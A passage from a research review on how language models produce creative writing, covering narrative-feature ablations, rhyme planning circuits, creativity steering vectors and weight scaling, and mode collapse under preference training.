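If the features serve narrative in general, removing them should also affect how well a model understands stories. Liu and colleagues tested this with XStoryCloze, in which a model reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. Gemma normally chose the right ending for 82.7% of the English stories. Removing its narrative features lowered its accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than removing random features did. For Llama, which started at 85.0%, the difference was 6.4 points. On OpenBookQA, which tests whether models can apply a given science fact to a new situation, removing the narrative features didn't hurt either model more than removing random ones did.

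The two tests differ in format as well as subject. The score for a story ending depends on the probability of a whole sentence, but the score for a science question depends on the probability of a single letter, A to D. The ablation may therefore do more harm to the prediction of prose in general. CosmosQA offers a fairer comparison because it asks about events in personal blog posts but uses the same letter format as the science test. On CosmosQA, Gemma lost 2.8 points and Llama lost 1.6 points relative to random ablation. Some of the effect seems specific to narrative, but the effect is much smaller when the format is the same.

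Results in other languages partly address the concern about surface features. The researchers chose all the components using English texts, but removing them also lowered Gemma's story-completion score by 7.6 points in Russian, 5.3 in Hindi and 5.0 in Chinese, relative to random ablation. Features that responded only to English pronouns or verb endings would be unlikely to have this effect. In Llama, however, removing the features caused no significant loss in these three languages, so its narrative features may depend more on English.

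The study also tested a theory that hallucination is a kind of storytelling, in which a model fills a gap in its knowledge with a plausible narrative. If that were right, removing the narrative features should make models favour true or well-supported answers. On TruthfulQA, which sets a true answer against common misconceptions, removing them raised accuracy by 2.8 points in Gemma and 2.5 in Llama relative to random ablation. But Gemma showed little ability to pick true answers even with the features intact, scoring 25.0% on this version of the test when guessing would give 22.6%.

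The other two tests compare answers that stay within a supplied text with answers that go beyond it. On FaithDial, Gemma got 2.0 points worse without its narrative features, the opposite of what the theory predicts, and Llama didn't change significantly. On BEGIN, neither model changed significantly. All three tests compare the probabilities of ready-made answers, so they don't measure whether the ablated models would invent less in their own writing. These results give little support to a link between narrative components and hallucination, though they don't rule one out.

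### What the ablations leave open

All three models are small base models. Post-training could change how strongly an assistant relies on the same features, or which features it uses when a user asks for a story.

A more serious gap is that Liu and colleagues didn't ablate the components they call "anti-narrative", which become less active as narrativity rises (correlations of −0.5 or below). If removing these components harmed explanations but not stories, the two styles would show a double dissociation, in which each style depends on parts that the other doesn't need. Without that test, explanation could simply be what the model produces when it can't sustain a story.

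Liu and colleagues' results also concern sets of hundreds or thousands of components. They make no claim about any single component, and they didn't trace how the components affect one another. They have good evidence that some parts of a network matter more for stories, but they haven't found a storytelling circuit.

### How a model plans a rhyme

Research on rhyme comes closer to identifying a circuit, because it traces how one feature affects another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written most of the line without considering the rhyme and chosen a rhyming word only at the end, or it might have planned to use "rabbit" from the start.

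To find out, the researchers built a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE. It learns to reproduce what the model's MLPs do, using only a few features at a time. This let them trace the word "rabbit" in the output back through the features that had contributed to it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The sound at the end of the first line had activated them.

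When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line tended to end in "habit" instead, and the words before it changed as well, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the ending changed only if they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a new end-word made the model finish its line with that word in 70% of cases.

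The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence rests on a small number of examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

### Rhyme in open models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method to test 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To move a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they averaged the activations for first lines ending in each rhyme and subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the residual stream at a single token. When that token was the last word of the first line, the second line usually took the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without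 the intervention.

They also checked whether the rest of the line led up to the new rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It supplied the new rhyme about as often as it restored the original rhyme in ordinary couplets, so the earlier words had adapted to the new ending, as they had in Haiku.

Models differ in which position in the text they draw the rhyme from. In Haiku it was the line break, but Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, also found differences between models. Simple probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different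 rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme then appeared in up to 63% of the second lines. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, although the same replacement worked at the last word of the first line, so these two models hardly use the rhyme information at the line break.

Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, most of these heads attend almost entirely to the rhyme word. Replacing the output of these five heads alone produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines, and a test limited to what the heads take from the rhyme word produced it in 57%. Replacing one head at a time had no measurable effect.

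Smaller models seem to write rhymes without planning them at the line break. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin added a rhyme-word feature at the line break, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme didn't change. Because this result could depend on the method used to find features, Jacopin also replaced all activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not a refutation, since Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger.

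Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a different mechanism in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The model starts the second line with little preparation. Partway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line activate and direct attention back to the end of the first line. The model then copies features for the rhyming sound from there. Steering these features changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models. But the words before the rhyme did not make the new ending any more likely, so Hanna and Ameisen see little sign that these models choose earlier words to lead up to the rhyme.

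This conflicts with the finding of Maar and colleagues that models of every size do so to some degree. Differences between the tests could explain the conflict. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in view and continued to steer while the model chose the last word, whereas Maar and colleagues removed the first line and tested what the second line suggested by itself. Hanna and Ameisen also took their features from transcoders, while Maar and colleagues took theirs from averages over many lines. Both groups agree that planning is stronger in larger models.

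### Is planning special to verse?

Models plan in ordinary sentences as well as in poetry, which makes planning features weaker candidates for components of a creative mode. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already have some idea of the noun. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" where it was correct, and multiplying them by five helped models that had been getting it wrong. These changes had almost no effect where the correct article was "a", probably because "a" is the model's default. Hanna and Ameisen found similar features for the choice between "is" and "are".

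Maar and colleagues got similar results for questions with a one-word answer. In all 23 models, steering at the end of a question changed both the answer and the article before it. Planning is therefore not unique to creative writing.

Planning doesn't happen in all text, however. When Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text from a large training corpus, the activations predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. Few texts determine a word that far in advance, so there may be nothing to plan. Rhyme may also be easier to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a study of early commitment in small models, reports that groups of rhyming words have their own transcoder features, while types in computer code and cooking terms do not form comparable clusters. A model might plan in those areas too, but this method couldn't find the plan.

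The parts that carry out the plan may still differ between tasks. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme from the first line to the second. Replacing only these heads' outputs with their outputs under steering recovered 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. The same heads contributed little to question answering, where a head in a later layer seemed more important. Maar and colleagues conclude that the two tasks use distinct circuits with a similar structure. Hanna and Ameisen likewise think models learn to plan piecemeal, with different mechanisms for articles and for couplets.

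This supports the components view in a narrow form. Some heads and features seem to specialise in rhyme rather than creativity. They would presumably also be active when a model writes a factual rhyme, such as a mnemonic for the number of days in each month, but they would be of little use in a prose story. The evidence for separate circuits comes mostly from one model and a handful of couplets, and it doesn't include a test of whether removing the rhyme heads leaves question answering intact.

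### Recall and reasoning

If components specialise by task, different kinds of factual answering should also use different components. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for such a division between remembering a fact and working out an answer. Their recall prompts included "What is the capital of France?" In one reasoning prompt, they stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. They also used puzzles in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver infers the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences.

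The researchers recorded the activity of each layer, head and neuron at the last token of the prompt, and looked for differences between recall and reasoning tasks. They classed 239 attention heads as specialised for recall, 219 for reasoning and 125 as mixed. About a third of the MLP neurons also met their criteria for a task preference, and these clustered around layers 4 and 22 of 28. They report that recall relies mainly on early layers and reasoning on later ones.

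They then disabled each group:

| Components disabled | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall group | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning group | −3% | −14% |
| Random group of equal size | −2% | −2% |

Each ablation mainly harmed its own task, a two-way comparison that the narrative study lacks. However, the experiment used only 60 prompts, 30 for each task, so a drop of 15% is four or five questions, and a change of 2% is less than one.

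The experiments use only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the abstract reports a consistent pattern across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families. The conclusion lists LLaMA and Mistral as models for future work. The layer results also fit poorly with the main claim. Two of the three layers that cross-validation consistently linked to reasoning are layers 1 and 2, near the start of the network. The layers linked to recall include 17, 19 and 25, which should be linked to reasoning if the claim were right.

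The tasks are also a problem, because the question about Paris contains all the information needed for the answer, while the question about France contains none of it. The components may therefore differ in whether they use information from the prompt or from the model's memory, rather than in whether they reason or recall. A model could also answer the Paris question from memory. Even a clean separation of reasoning from recall would be weak evidence about storytelling, since a story draws on both remembered facts and inference. Anthropic's study of Haiku describes a circuit that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which is more relevant to when a model recalls and when it invents.

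## The view that one shared network is steered between styles

A small change is often enough to alter a model's style. The two teacher prompts differ only in the requested genre, and researchers have obtained similar shifts by adding one vector to the residual stream or by enlarging a small share of the weights. The steering interpretation builds on this evidence and treats styles as different settings of one shared network. A story and an explanation about a teacher need the same grammar, the same vocabulary and much of the same knowledge about schools, so learning all of this twice would be inefficient. The network more plausibly learned it once and uses it for both styles.

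The setting would also be low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers are enough to specify it. For example, a researcher who adds a fixed direction to the residual stream controls one number, the direction's strength. If changing that number moves the model from plain to creative writing, the same machinery may well produce both. In that case, a creativity direction found on one task should work on others, and a medium strength should give a style in between. It should also be hard to change how the network writes creatively without changing how it does everything else.

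### How to build a steering vector

The usual method is the one that Maar and colleagues used for rhymes. The researcher takes two sets of texts that contrast in one property, such as imaginative and dull writing prompts, and subtracts their average activations at one layer:

v = (average activation on imaginative prompts) − (average activation on dull prompts)

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as their language, mostly cancels out. During generation, the researcher adds a multiple of the result to the stream:

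new stream = old stream + λv

A larger λ steers the model more strongly, and a negative λ steers it in the opposite direction. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) gives a general form in which the strength can vary by layer and token position. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the method usually needs less data than fine-tuning, doesn't change the weights and takes little compute to run. Researchers have found directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment.

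Why steering works is less clear, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges. That paper builds on a mathematical argument that if a model has learned to track the odds between a concept and its opposite, every change that makes the concept more likely points in the same direction.

The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, including differences that the researcher didn't intend. A vector can also weaken, fail or reverse on new inputs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites this 2024 finding as a concern for safety work.

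### A creativity direction in Llama-3-8B

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity*, made an early attempt at a creativity vector. They took 500 prompts from a public collection for fiction writers and had GPT-4o write a version of each with the creative element removed. They computed the difference in average activations between the two sets at layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, scaled it to length 1 and added it with a hand-chosen strength of 3.

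They also used the direction to score text, by averaging the direction's cosine similarity with the model's activations during generation. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) On new prompts, the original versions scored much higher than the dull ones. The dull prompts also scored high after the researchers added the vector, but this is weak evidence, because adding a vector to the activations makes them more similar to it almost by definition.

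Adding the vector changed the writing. One dull prompt described survivors of an apocalypse who follow the advice of a Magic Eight Ball, though nothing significant happens. The unsteered model commented on the idea and asked the user what it might mean. The steered model wrote a scene in which a survivor named Arin asks the ball whether the group will find salvation. The larger Llama-3-70B was about as good as a human annotator at judging which text in each pair, one steered and one unsteered, was more creative, with agreement above 70%.

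However, it's doubtful that the direction represents creativity. GPT-4o made the prompts dull mainly by removing events. For example, it turned a space tanker's crash into a routine delivery and made an interrogation end quickly without surprises. The direction may therefore encode eventfulness, or the difference between telling a story and discussing one, and it may work by activating narrative components like those Liu and colleagues found. Olson and colleagues say that their notion of creativity is closely tied to creative writing and its usual subjects.

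A clear instruction could also outweigh the vector. When they asked for a boring story about an ordinary town and applied the vector at layer 8, 16, 24 or 32, the model wrote about a quiet Midwestern town called Oakdale every time.

### Prompts as a creativity control

A written request may adjust the same internal setting as a steering vector. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to convert written instructions into steering vectors, which worked about as well as putting the instructions in the prompt. This shows that a vector can often replace a prompt, but similar performance doesn't prove that the two act on the same components, and the study wasn't about creativity.

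In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much prompts affect the originality of models' ideas. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times per model, and an automated scorer rated originality from 1 to 5. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and the choice of model for 41%. Another 12% came from particular prompts suiting particular models, and 11% from differences between repeated runs. The prompt hardly affected how many ideas a model gave (4% of the variance).

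Three prompts raised originality: telling the model "You are the most creative person on the planet", suggesting that it think across fields such as art and survival, and warning it against generic ideas. Rewording or reordering the basic request, adding typing errors, or telling the model to think step by step made little difference.

The models responded very differently to the prompts. The "most creative person" prompt raised Gemma 3 27B's score about 2.1 standard deviations above its own average, but Llama 3.3 70B's by only 0.48. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the 12 models on this prompt and as low as eleventh on others. Haase and colleagues think the prompt brings out an ability that some models already have. This fits the steering interpretation, but they measured only outputs, and the results would look the same if the prompt activated separate creative components. The percentages also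 depend on the choice of prompts, and the prompt's share would have been far smaller with ten rewordings of one request.

Morain and Ventura (2025), in *Is Prompt Engineering the Creativity Knob for Large Language Models?*, found much less effect. They compared four ways of getting jokes, poems, six-word stories and very short fiction:

- The basic prompt asked for a new and original piece of a certain length.
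- A hand-written prompt told the model that it was a Pulitzer-winning author and described the themes and emotions to aim for.
- An automatic method called OPRO rewrote the prompt over 100 rounds to raise the scores that GPT-4o gave the results.
- DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, received the basic prompt. GPT-4o wrote the pieces for the other three methods.

The survey drew 189 responses. On five-point scales for quality, novelty and creativity, the four averages were between 3.24 and 3.33. The only significant difference, 0.09 points, was between the hand-written prompt and R1. When people ranked the pieces, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last, the basic prompt scored highest at 2.74. OPRO scored lowest at 2.15, significantly below the other three.

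OPRO's prompts also produced the least varied pieces. Its prompt for six-word stories included an instruction to focus on love, loss or transformation, and GPT-4o's stories were on average less than half as far apart in meaning as those from the basic prompt (0.185 against 0.392). Adding instructions to a request for creativity can make the model's writing less varied, because each instruction excludes some answers.

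The two studies may disagree partly because of their judges. GPT-4o rated OPRO's pieces 0.76 points higher than humans did, but rated those from the basic prompt only 0.19 points higher. Haase and colleagues relied entirely on an automated scorer developed for this test. Its scores rose with the length of an idea, so it may also give some prompts higher scores for the wrong reasons. Both studies asked for original ideas even in their basic prompts, so they measure how much a stronger request adds to a simple one, not the difference between an ordinary answer and a creative one.

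### Blending styles and spreading answers apart

If two styles are settings of one control, mixing their vectors should produce a style in between. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Creative Collision*, tested this with the styles of two film directors, Steven Spielberg, whom they treat as optimistic, and Martin Scorsese, whom they treat as morally dark. They built each director's vector by comparing 100 film excerpts with 100 neutral passages in a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. A classifier then rated the moral tone of the scenes the steered model wrote from −1 (dark) to +1 (hopeful).

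When Sahoo and Shenk steered one layer at a time, both vectors had their largest effect at layer 28, about −0.50 for Scorsese and +0.47 for Spielberg. They infer that this layer is a shared hub for moral tone and suggest that the directors may be opposite ends of one line. But a layer contains many attention heads and thousands of neurons, so two styles can peak at the same layer without using the same parts of it. The vectors' cosine similarity of 0.29 is also evidence against a single line, because it means they pointed partly the same way, whereas opposite ends of a line would give −1.

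The blends didn't behave like points on a scale either. With the vectors added at layers 20 to 38, the darkest scenes came from a blend of three-quarters Spielberg and one-quarter Scorsese, which scored about −0.38. The pure Scorsese vector scored near zero. At a higher strength, every blend scored about zero. Sahoo and Shenk think steering this hard pushes the activations too far from anything the model produces on ordinary text.

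Blends did seem more coherent than pure styles at high strength, but the geometry largely explains this. If α is Scorsese's share and ρ the cosine similarity of the two unit vectors, the mixture's squared length is

1 − 2α(1 − α)(1 − ρ)

An equal mixture with ρ = 0.29 has a length of about 0.80, so it steers the model 20% less strongly. The coherence measure was also lenient, because it rewarded text to which the unsteered model assigned high probability. Some high-scoring blends consisted of very long run-on sentences.

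*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to increase variety without a fixed steering direction. The method generates several answers to one question in parallel. At every token it computes a separate vector for each answer, all at right angles to one another, to spread the answers' activations as widely as possible. On tasks in software test-case writing and scientific discovery, it gave more varied answers than ordinary sampling without a loss of quality.

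This weakens one argument for a creativity direction. If pushing activations away from their usual path is enough to make answers more varied, some of a "creativity" vector's effect could come from the push itself, whatever its direction. Comparing the vector with a random one of the same length would test this, but Olson and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Changing weights instead of activations

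*CreativityNeuro*, which appeared in July 2026, describes a method of the same name that makes a lasting change to the weights. It needs only pairs of short instructions, with no scored examples or training. The researchers wrote six sets, each with ten creative and ten plain instructions. One set contrasts "Surprise me" with "Be precise", and another contrasts unusual uses for a brick with common uses in construction.

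The method first gives every weight an importance score for each kind of instruction. Wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input j of a layer to output i, and xⱼ is the activation of that input at one token. The score is

Sᵢⱼ = Σ |Wᵢⱼ| · |xⱼ|

where the sum runs over every token of every instruction in the set. A weight scores high if it is large and its input is often strongly active. The formula comes from work on pruning, in which engineers delete the least important weights to make a network smaller.

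The researchers then select the top-scoring share of weights in each layer for the creative instructions, leaving out any that are also in the top share for the plain ones. They multiply the selected weights by 1 + α, so an α of 0.5 increases each weight by half. They tried top shares from 1% to 20% and values of α from 0.1 to 2, with some smaller values for two models that needed a gentler change.

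The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the main test, the Divergent Association Task, each model had to name ten unrelated nouns. The score is 100 times the average distance between the first seven valid words, measured with a standard table of word vectors. The researchers then converted the scores to percentiles among 9,297 people.

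| Method | Average human percentile |
|---|---|
| CreativityNeuro | 94.1 |
| Activation steering, vector from scored answers | 93.9 |
| Prompting | 87.9 |
| Activation steering, vector from instructions only | 87.8 |

The gap of 0.2 between the top two methods is too small to mean much, especially because the researchers used this same test to choose the best combination of settings and instruction set for each model. The bottom two rows are more relevant to the steering interpretation, because a vector built from creative and plain instructions did almost exactly as well as creative examples in the prompt. One would expect this if both adjust the same setting.

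CreativityNeuro also made the models less repetitive. An unmodified model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its answers on average, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common in all three model families. CreativityNeuro lowered this share by 10.2 percentage points, and activation steering lowered it by 6.6.

### Does the effect carry over to other tasks?

A general creativity control should also help with tasks other than listing nouns. The researchers recruited 720 people to rate the models' answers on two more open-ended tasks: the alternative-uses test and the "Task Task", in which the models invented challenges for a game show. Each person rated five ordinary answers and five from a steered model without knowing which were which.

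CreativityNeuro raised originality on the alternative-uses test by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, with a significant gain in four of the six models, and raised surprise by 0.43. On the game-show task, originality rose by 0.40 and overall creativity by 0.24. The suggested uses also became less useful. One of the best-rated was to hollow out a book and turn it into a giant marimba, which people found original and surprising but not very practical. The ratings cover only 20 steered and 20 ordinary texts for each model, task and method, so a few unusually good answers could have noticeably influenced the results.

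Activation steering matched CreativityNeuro on the noun task but did not reliably improve these ratings. This counts against the idea that a single direction controls creativity in general. However, the researchers built the steering vector from each model's best and worst answers to the noun task, so it may mostly encode how to choose unrelated nouns. A vector built from creative and dull answers to many tasks would be a fairer test. On the alternative-uses test, the vector made a model's answers less similar to one another (by 6.6%, against 2.4% for CreativityNeuro), but raters did not judge them more original.

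The effect of CreativityNeuro is spread through much of the network. On the noun task, changing weights in only the later layers gave the full gain, but this required about half of the layers on average, and 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The best single layer in each model gave 50% to 72% of the gain.

### Are creative weights separate from factual ones?

The experiment most relevant to the steering interpretation tested what else the change affects. The researchers gave the altered models 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.13 percentage points, or about 16 questions.

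They then tried to protect the models' factual ability. They scored the weights' importance on 20 MMLU questions and removed the top-scoring share from the set to be enlarged, which cut the set roughly in half. The gain on the noun task grew by 1.33 percentile points, but MMLU accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points. If creative and factual weights were separate, MMLU accuracy should have recovered while the gain on the noun task remained.

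The researchers conclude that divergent thinking (producing many different answers to an open question) and factual reasoning are "functionally entangled" in the weights. They connect this to evidence that single components serve several unrelated purposes, and suggest that it may be hard for a model to do both kinds of thinking well at once. This would fit the steering view, since shared components are hard to adjust for one purpose only.

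But if the same weights served creativity and MMLU, and the importance scores identified them correctly, the protected set would have left them out. MMLU accuracy would then have recovered, and the creative gain would have shrunk. The opposite happened in both cases, which suggests that the scores don't identify the weights MMLU depends on. The researchers accept that the entanglement may be an artefact of the measure.

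The measure is questionable because it reflects a weight's size and the activity of its input, but not the weight's effect on the model's answer. The cut-off makes this worse. Suppose a weight scores 10 on the creative instructions and 9.5 on the plain ones, and the cut-off is 9.8 for both. The method classes the weight as specifically creative, although its input was only about 5% more active on the creative instructions. Many of the selected weights may be similarly borderline, and a weight just below the MMLU cut-off can still matter a great deal for MMLU.

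The paper reports no control that enlarges an equal number of randomly chosen weights by the same factor. Such a change might also lower the MMLU score by about three points, in which case the loss would reflect general damage. The further drop of 0.71 points is only three or four questions out of 500.

The measure must have some value, though, because an earlier method called MathNeuro used the same scores to find weights for mathematics. Enlarging those weights improved results on a mathematics benchmark by 4% to 17% without lowering MMLU accuracy. Creativity may be harder to separate than mathematics, or a few instructions such as "Be weird" may be less effective for finding the relevant weights than real exam problems are. Entanglement could also lie in how weights combine, which scoring each weight separately would miss.

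Other evidence suggests that creativity and accuracy aren't opposite ends of a single control. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) tested three methods for reducing false statements on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Chain-of-verification, in which a model checks its own draft, increased divergent thinking. DoLa, which compares the predictions of later and earlier layers, reduced it. Giving the model retrieved documents made little difference. If a single control governed both creativity and accuracy, all three methods should have reduced divergent thinking.

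### One direction for one kind of response

The clearest case of control by one direction comes from the August 2026 study by Jalal-Kamali, which was not about creativity. Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests that conflict mildly with common values, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. It asked for clarification on 42 of them.

Jalal-Kamali recorded the model's activations just before it began each reply. A probe trained on these activations predicted whether the model would ask for clarification with up to 87% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Part of this accuracy may reflect how ambiguous each request was, because a probe on a much smaller model that had not written the replies reached 72%. To test whether the information affects behaviour, Jalal-Kamali built a steering vector at layer 40 from 50 of the requests and applied it to the other 50.

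| Strength of the vector | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that asked for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Without steering, the rate of the behaviour was 40%. Steering along the direction lowered it to 0% at one extreme and raised it to 86% at the other, which is the range given in the published summary ("from 0% to 86%"). Reaching these extremes took a steering vector about as large as the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, but the replies stayed fluent and relevant.

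Jalal-Kamali then removed the direction from the stream at every layer. Requests for clarification fell from 21 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most replies but barely changed how often the model asked for clarification. The model therefore relies on this direction in ordinary use, though not for every request for clarification.

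### A switch in front of separate machinery

This result shows that one direction can largely determine which of two responses a model gives, but it doesn't show that the same components produce both. A steering vector could activate one set of heads and features for clarifying questions and leave another set, for direct answers, inactive.

Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so a vector added at layer 40 can affect everything the second half of the network computes. Olson and colleagues added theirs at layer 8 of 32. In both models, the layers after the intervention could contain separate components for each style that respond to the same direction. CreativityNeuro is harder to describe as a switch because its effect depends on many layers, but enlarging weights across those layers could also strengthen specialised components.

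Steering can act through specialised components. Maar and colleagues changed the rhyme of a couplet by adding one vector at one token, and in Gemma2 9B two attention heads carried most of the effect to the second line. Researchers who had only added the vector could have concluded that a single number controlled a shared network. Evidence for steering is therefore not by itself evidence against the view that different styles use different components.

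Combining steering with ablation could separate the two possibilities. A researcher could remove the narrative features from a model, add a storytelling vector and see whether the model writes stories again. If it doesn't, the vector was probably working through those features. If it does, the model can write stories without those features, which strengthens the case that storytelling shares machinery with other styles. Liu and colleagues ablated components without steering, and Olson and colleagues steered without ablating any.

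## How post-training narrows a model's answers

Prompts and steering vectors shift a model's style temporarily, but post-training changes it permanently. Post-training also tends to concentrate the model's probability on fewer answers. Researchers call this mode collapse when a model keeps giving the same few outputs although many others would be acceptable ("mode" is the statistical term for a most probable output). Because post-training changes the weights, the narrowing is already present in the logits, before the sampler applies temperature. The instruction-tuned model that put nearly all its probability on the number 17 is an extreme case.

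### What preference training rewards

Preference training starts with raters choosing the better of two answers. A reward model then learns a score r for each answer, so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The number β therefore sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, needs no separate reward model but has the same best solution:

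π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's new probability is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), and Z rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each 50% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer A. A reward model that fits these ratings scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.4055. With β at 0.1, the odds of A against B are exp(4.055), or about 57.7 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98.3% of the time, even though 40% of raters prefer B. The entropy of the choice falls from 0.69 to 0.09 nats.

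*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general rule that, when the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model's odds of giving answer A equal the raters' odds of preferring A, raised to the power 1/β. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model would answer A at different levels of support among raters.

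| β | 52% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 98.3% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 99.97% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A β of 0.1 sharpens the raters' preferences in the same way that a temperature of 0.1 sharpens a next-token distribution. In this example, sampling at a temperature of 10 could restore the 60/40 split, but that temperature would have to apply to every token, and the text would become incoherent at much lower temperatures. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. It often gave the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient. At a temperature of 1.4 the stories varied more, but one of the published examples deteriorates into non-words and fragments of computer code.

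### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, which seems odd because without any penalty the best solution would be to answer A every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty opposes. The worked example supports the second explanation, since A's share rises towards 100% as β approaches zero.

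Slocum and colleagues' complaint is more specific, however. The KL penalty is the sum of two terms, so the objective is equivalent to

average reward + β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The middle term rewards entropy. The last is a cross-entropy, which penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference model. One coefficient controls both, so a developer who wants more variety also has to keep the model closer to the reference model, including its faults. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy term its own coefficient, α. With α at 1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, training would preserve the 60/40 split. In practice, values between the standard setting and 1 worked best, because quality declined when α was high.

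*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the best solution. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak because that probability can be very small. In the example, B keeps a probability of 1.7%, so a user who asked 50 times would have a 42% chance of never seeing it.

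*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to fitting the model to the distribution π*, so if π* is narrow, even a perfect training algorithm will produce a narrow model. The paper also identifies a problem with tied rewards. If two correct solutions to a mathematics problem earn the same reward, but the reference model gives one of them nine times the probability of the other, the ratio is still nine to one after training, whatever the value of β. Such ties are common in mathematics and code, where a program often checks only whether the answer is right.

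Another explanation is that the direction of the KL divergence causes the narrowing. Reverse KL, the standard version, is thought to settle on one peak of a distribution, while forward KL is thought to cover them all. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, gives this account and proposes an approximation to forward KL. But GX-Chen and colleagues found that replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one tends to give a narrow target too. The two papers don't strictly conflict, because *Beyond Mode Collapse* also changes the distribution that the model has to match. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good answers that have low probability under the reference model, until all good answers have the same probability in π*. They report more variety without a loss of quality.

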